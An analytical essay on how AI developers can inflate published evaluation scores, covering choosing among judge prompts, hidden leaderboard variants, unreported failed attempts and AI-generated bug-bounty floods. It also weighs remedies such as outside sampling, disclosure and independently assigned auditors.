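Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a judge's instructions, all of them reasonable, and the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so reporting the best one adds about 3.7 points. Trying five versions adds 2.3 points and trying 100 adds 5.0. The published margin of error doesn't include this gain, because it is calculated as if the developer had run one measurement.

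Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how much the judge's instructions can change a score. GPT-4.1 compared the same answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, written for 500 prompts, under eight sets of instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, where 50 is a tie. It came out ahead under all four sets that let the judge reason first and slightly behind under all four that asked only for a verdict.

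Scores also varied by chance. Three identical runs of the default instructions gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On the benchmark's own scoring, those runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, so a developer could publish only the second. Repeating a measurement exposes this variation but not a convenient choice of instructions, because a chosen set can score consistently. One of the bare-verdict sets scored 49.3 and 49.4 in two runs.

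The effect can be much larger for safety claims. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of its prompt. Rewording the prompt changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The ranking of the six models changed much less (on average, about one pair in 18 swapped places), so the choice of wording weakens a claim that a model is safe more than a claim that it is safer than another.

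Even very accurate judges leave some room. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judge designs that compared answers to hard questions with known correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but switching the judge model changed the share of errors that favoured the answer by up to 56.1 points. The pass rate exceeds the true rate by

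error rate × (2 × share of errors that favour the answer − 1)

With an error rate of 3.5%, a change of 56 points in that share moves the pass rate by about 4 points. Two developers could therefore use equally accurate judges and report pass rates about 4 points apart.

Researchers who use language models to label texts have the same freedom. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. Some of those differences may be real, with too few human labels to detect them, but that can't explain why at least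 one combination also reversed the direction of a real difference in 68.3% of cases.

Even an honest researcher who picked one of the better models and a reasonable prompt at random would have reached a wrong conclusion about a third of the time. A reader of the study can't tell whether the choice was lucky or deliberate.

Human labels remove most of the reward for trying many judges. If a developer corrects all 20 judges with the same random labelled sample, a lenient judge loses its advantage. The remaining error comes mostly from the luck of the sample, which the corrected scores share. The developer could still draw several samples and keep the best. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem by drawing the human-coded sample 20 times and showing all the results. But each draw contained 30% of the documents, so the 20 draws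 together needed human codes for nearly all of them, which is impossible when no one has read the outputs.

### Publishing only the successes

In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results. Hand-picked examples like these don't show how often the system succeeds, however carefully one reads them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each result, less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. If it solved one problem in 40, each solution cost about $80,000, including the failed attempts.

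The people who do the work and the people who announce it may also have different incentives. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper. Fournier-Facio blamed a "big PR machine" for the announcement's claim of a decade without progress, which OpenAI later reworded.

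Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, let a few companies test many model variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

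To measure the benefit of submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

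Part of the second gap may be real, since a company that picks its best variant usually releases a better model. The winning score still overstates that model's quality, and only new votes on the chosen variant would correct it. The paper's simulations are a weaker guide to the size of the gain, because one passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 points for 20.

### What a selected result can still tell an evaluator

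An evaluator can sometimes learn more from selected results than from random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random results. Which group is more informative depends on how the noise is distributed, and with normally distributed noise it is the selected results.

The example with 20 judge prompts shows why. A single score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 is 3.7 points too high on average, but its own standard deviation is only about 1.05 points, because the top score varies less from one set of 20 to the next than a single score does. An evaluator who knows about the 20 prompts can subtract 3.7 and get a better estimate than one random prompt would give. (Averaging all 20 would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.45.)

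The condition involves the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the chance of getting a lower value. When noise adds to the true score, selection improves the evidence if the logarithm of this rate curves downward, as it does for normal noise, and makes it worse if the logarithm curves upward. Selection makes the evidence worse with exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, because the highest of 20 draws varies about 26% more than a single draw.

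To correct a score for selection, the evaluator must know how many results the developer chose from. If the developer tried 200 prompts and the evaluator assumes 20, the corrected score is still 1.8 points too high. If the evaluator doesn't suspect selection at all, the score is 5.5 points too high. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of the theory. The people playing researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicts, but the people playing evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from the ability to manipulate the sample.

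Evaluators who suspect selection can cause a different loss, which falls on honest developers too. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who knows which policies are available and puts one forward to a responder who can evaluate it only some of the time. In the paper's example, most of the eight policies are good for both sides, and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal. The proposer puts forward a mutually beneficial policy 84% of the time, but a responder who can't judge the proposal accepts it only 17% of the time, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to cheat.

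| How the policy gets chosen | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Random draw | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Proposer commits to mutually beneficial policies | 1.47 | 0.53 |

The proposer does 55% better by letting a random draw decide. The paper isn't about AI, and a developer choosing which proof to show differs somewhat from the proposer because it also wants to show its best work. But the reasoning suggests that a developer with a good system, unlike one with a bad system, may gain by letting outsiders draw the sample if buyers would otherwise be suspicious.

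### When an audit makes honesty pay

An outsider who rereads some of the outputs can change what a developer gains from exaggerating. A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the falsehood × penalty > gain from the falsehood

Suppose a developer claims that 1% of its answers are faulty when 5% are. An auditor who reads 30 random answers will find at least one fault 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). If the developer faces a one-in-five chance of an audit and is penalized whenever the auditor finds a fault, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.79 × the full penalty. The full penalty therefore has to be more than 6.4 times the gain from the false claim to outweigh it.

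That calculation treats a single fault as proof of a false claim, which it isn't. If the 1% claim is true, 30 readings still turn up a fault 26% of the time. The auditor needs a rule that tolerates a few faults, and such a rule needs more readings to work:

| Readings and rule for a penalty | 5% faulty | 2% faulty | 1% faulty, as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 readings, any fault | 79% | 45% | 26% |
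| 30 readings, two or more faults | 45% | 12% | 4% |
| 300 readings, seven or more faults | 99% | 39% | 3% |

The figures give the chance that the developer pays the penalty. Since an honest developer sometimes pays too, only the extra risk from lying deters it. With 30 readings and no tolerance, that extra risk is 79% minus 26%, and the penalty has to be about 9.5 times the gain. With 300 readings it has to be about 5.2 times the gain, but the reading takes 15 hours instead of an hour and a half.

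Any such scheme can miss small exaggerations, as the middle column shows. If a developer claims a 1% fault rate when the true rate is 2%, even 300 readings usually miss the difference. A developer that exaggerates a little therefore runs little risk, although it may also gain less.

The model also assumes that the penalty is large enough to deter the developer. A start-up that raises money on a headline figure may gain more than the whole firm was worth before, and it can't lose more than it has. Penalties that arrive a year after the announcement also deter less, particularly when the developer has replaced the AI model by then.

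### Tests for applicants who want to pass

Drug regulators have long dealt with applicants who know more about the product than the regulators do. Economists and statisticians model this as a game. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the regulator announces its test, and the applicant then decides whether to submit a product. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the evaluator offers a contract under which the applicant pays for the experiment and receives a reward that depends on the result.

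One aim of such a contract is to keep ineffective products from making money on average. Suppose an experiment costs the applicant C, approval is worth R, and an ineffective product passes by luck with probability α. Submitting it is profitable on average if αR is greater than C, so the evaluator should set α no higher than C/R. If the experiment costs $1 million and approval is worth $50 million, α should be at most 2%. At the customary 5%, an applicant with an ineffective product would receive an average of $2.5 million for each $1 million experiment.

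The limit is still C/R if applicants can try again after failing. They need 1/α attempts on average, at a total cost of C/α, which exceeds R exactly when α is below C/R. This matters for AI because AI tests are cheap to repeat. If a test run costs $1,000 and a good headline is worth $1 million, α has to be 0.1% or lower. An evaluator who uses the usual 5% gives developers an incentive to rerun the test until they pass.

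Two later papers propose ways to learn what the applicant privately knows. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers several tests at different prices, and the applicant's choice reveals how likely it thinks its product is to be ineffective. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), a developer must state the size of the effect before the experiment, under rules meant to make it report what it believes.

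A strict test also discourages owners from submitting good products they aren't sure of. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, look for the threshold that best balances wrong approvals against wrong rejections when applicants respond to it, and they check their model on public data about drug approvals. Applying any of this to an AI developer requires someone with the power to withhold approval, which a newspaper reader looking at a headline figure doesn't have.

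### Recipients who pay for the checking

Sending doubtful AI outputs to somebody else can be profitable even if nearly all of them are worthless. Google's programme for reporting security flaws in its open-source software paid between $100 and $31,337 per valid report before Google paused it in October. Language models have made reports easy to write, but somebody at Google or in an open-source project still has to read each one.

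Suppose a report costs $1 to produce, and one in 100 is valid and earns $500. The sender makes $4 per report on average. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, Google spends 50 hours on review for every valid flaw, and none of that work falls on the sender. Once the report is written, the sender has no reason to check it, because there is no penalty for sending an invalid one.

Google's statement that most of the automated reports were invalid is an aggregate claim with no published count, though people presumably did read the reports. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, will deal with those it had already received, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge,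 2026), the company had warned about a surge of machine-written reports in March and had spent much of 2026 praising AI as a way to find bugs.

Other projects reached the same point earlier. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty scheme after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty also temporarily stopped taking new reports. Closing a programme stops the unwanted submissions, but it also turns away people who would have reported real flaws.

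A deposit would be more selective. If Google kept $5 for each invalid report, the sender in the example would lose about 95 cents per report on average. Someone whose reports are valid half the time would hardly notice the charge. However, some honest researchers would object to paying, especially since Google would decide which reports were invalid and keep the money.

Inside companies, the burden falls on colleagues. In a survey of 154 American research professionals described in the Observer piece, 90% said they spent about seven hours a week repairing AI outputs before senior managers saw them. The survey appears to come from the author's own firm, so here too the party publishing the number also did the counting.

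### Remedies and their weak points

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings in advance and report the results from all of them. Yorke similarly recommends choosing a few alternative setups beforehand and running each twice. These steps prevent a developer from choosing among results only if it hasn't already seen them. A developer that can privately run the judge on the same outputs will register the setup it knows scores well. Registration therefore has to come before the outputs exist, or someone else has to choose the outputs after registration.

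Outsiders can draw the sample without holding the data. The developer publishes a numbered list of digital fingerprints, one for each output, which reveal nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered the text. A public lottery then picks 500 numbers, and the developer hands those outputs to the readers, who check them against the fingerprints. The developer can't swap a bad answer for a good one, but it can leave bad answers off the list. To catch that, an auditor has to compare the length of the list with an independent count, such as billing records. For private conversations, this works only if users consent to strangers reading them.

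Publishing failures shows readers how many attempts a company made to get its reported score. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Chatbot Arena could enforce these rules because it counts the tests itself, but nobody outside a company can count the tests it runs on its own computers. A company that publishes its failures voluntarily may also look worse than a competitor that doesn't, which is a good reason to require every company to publish them. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard disclosure form for scores from automated judges, including how the evaluators validated them and what their limitations are. The form would make omissions easier to see, but it would still rely on what the developer chooses to report.

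Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could see the discarded runs as well as the published ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial example, limited by Anthropic's heavy redactions. Some secrecy is legitimate, as a full account of a model's dangerous failures could help people reproduce them. But if the company decides what to redact, it again controls which findings become public, which the evaluators were meant to prevent. One compromise is to let evaluators say how many things they could not disclose, what kind they were, and whether they would change the conclusion. Evaluators who need the company's permission to return may still soften what they write.

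Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In the audit model, this raises the chance of an audit to 1, so if an audit is nearly certain to detect a false claim, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. But if auditors only check that a company has written procedures and followed them, they may never read an output, and a false claim about accuracy could survive. Developers also now replace their leading models within months, so an annual audit may cover a system that few people still use.

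The time needed to read a sample of outputs is a weaker objection than it seems for ordinary answers, because 300 readings take about two working days. It is a strong objection for research proofs, because a specialist can take a week to read one. The work is also a greater burden for small companies, because a start-up with a million answers needs as many readings as a company with billions.

The most serious objection is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports a false claim may lose next year's contract. If auditors report only half of the falsehoods they find, the penalty has to double to deter false claims as well as before. A company that hires several auditors and publishes only the most favorable report is again choosing the best of several scores.

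A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. It could also have a second reader recheck part of each audit. If an auditor had passed ten faulty answers out of 300 as good, a second reader who checked 30 of the 300 at random would find at least one of the ten about two times in three. This would take another hour and a half of reading, and the second reader would need only the 30 answers from the company.
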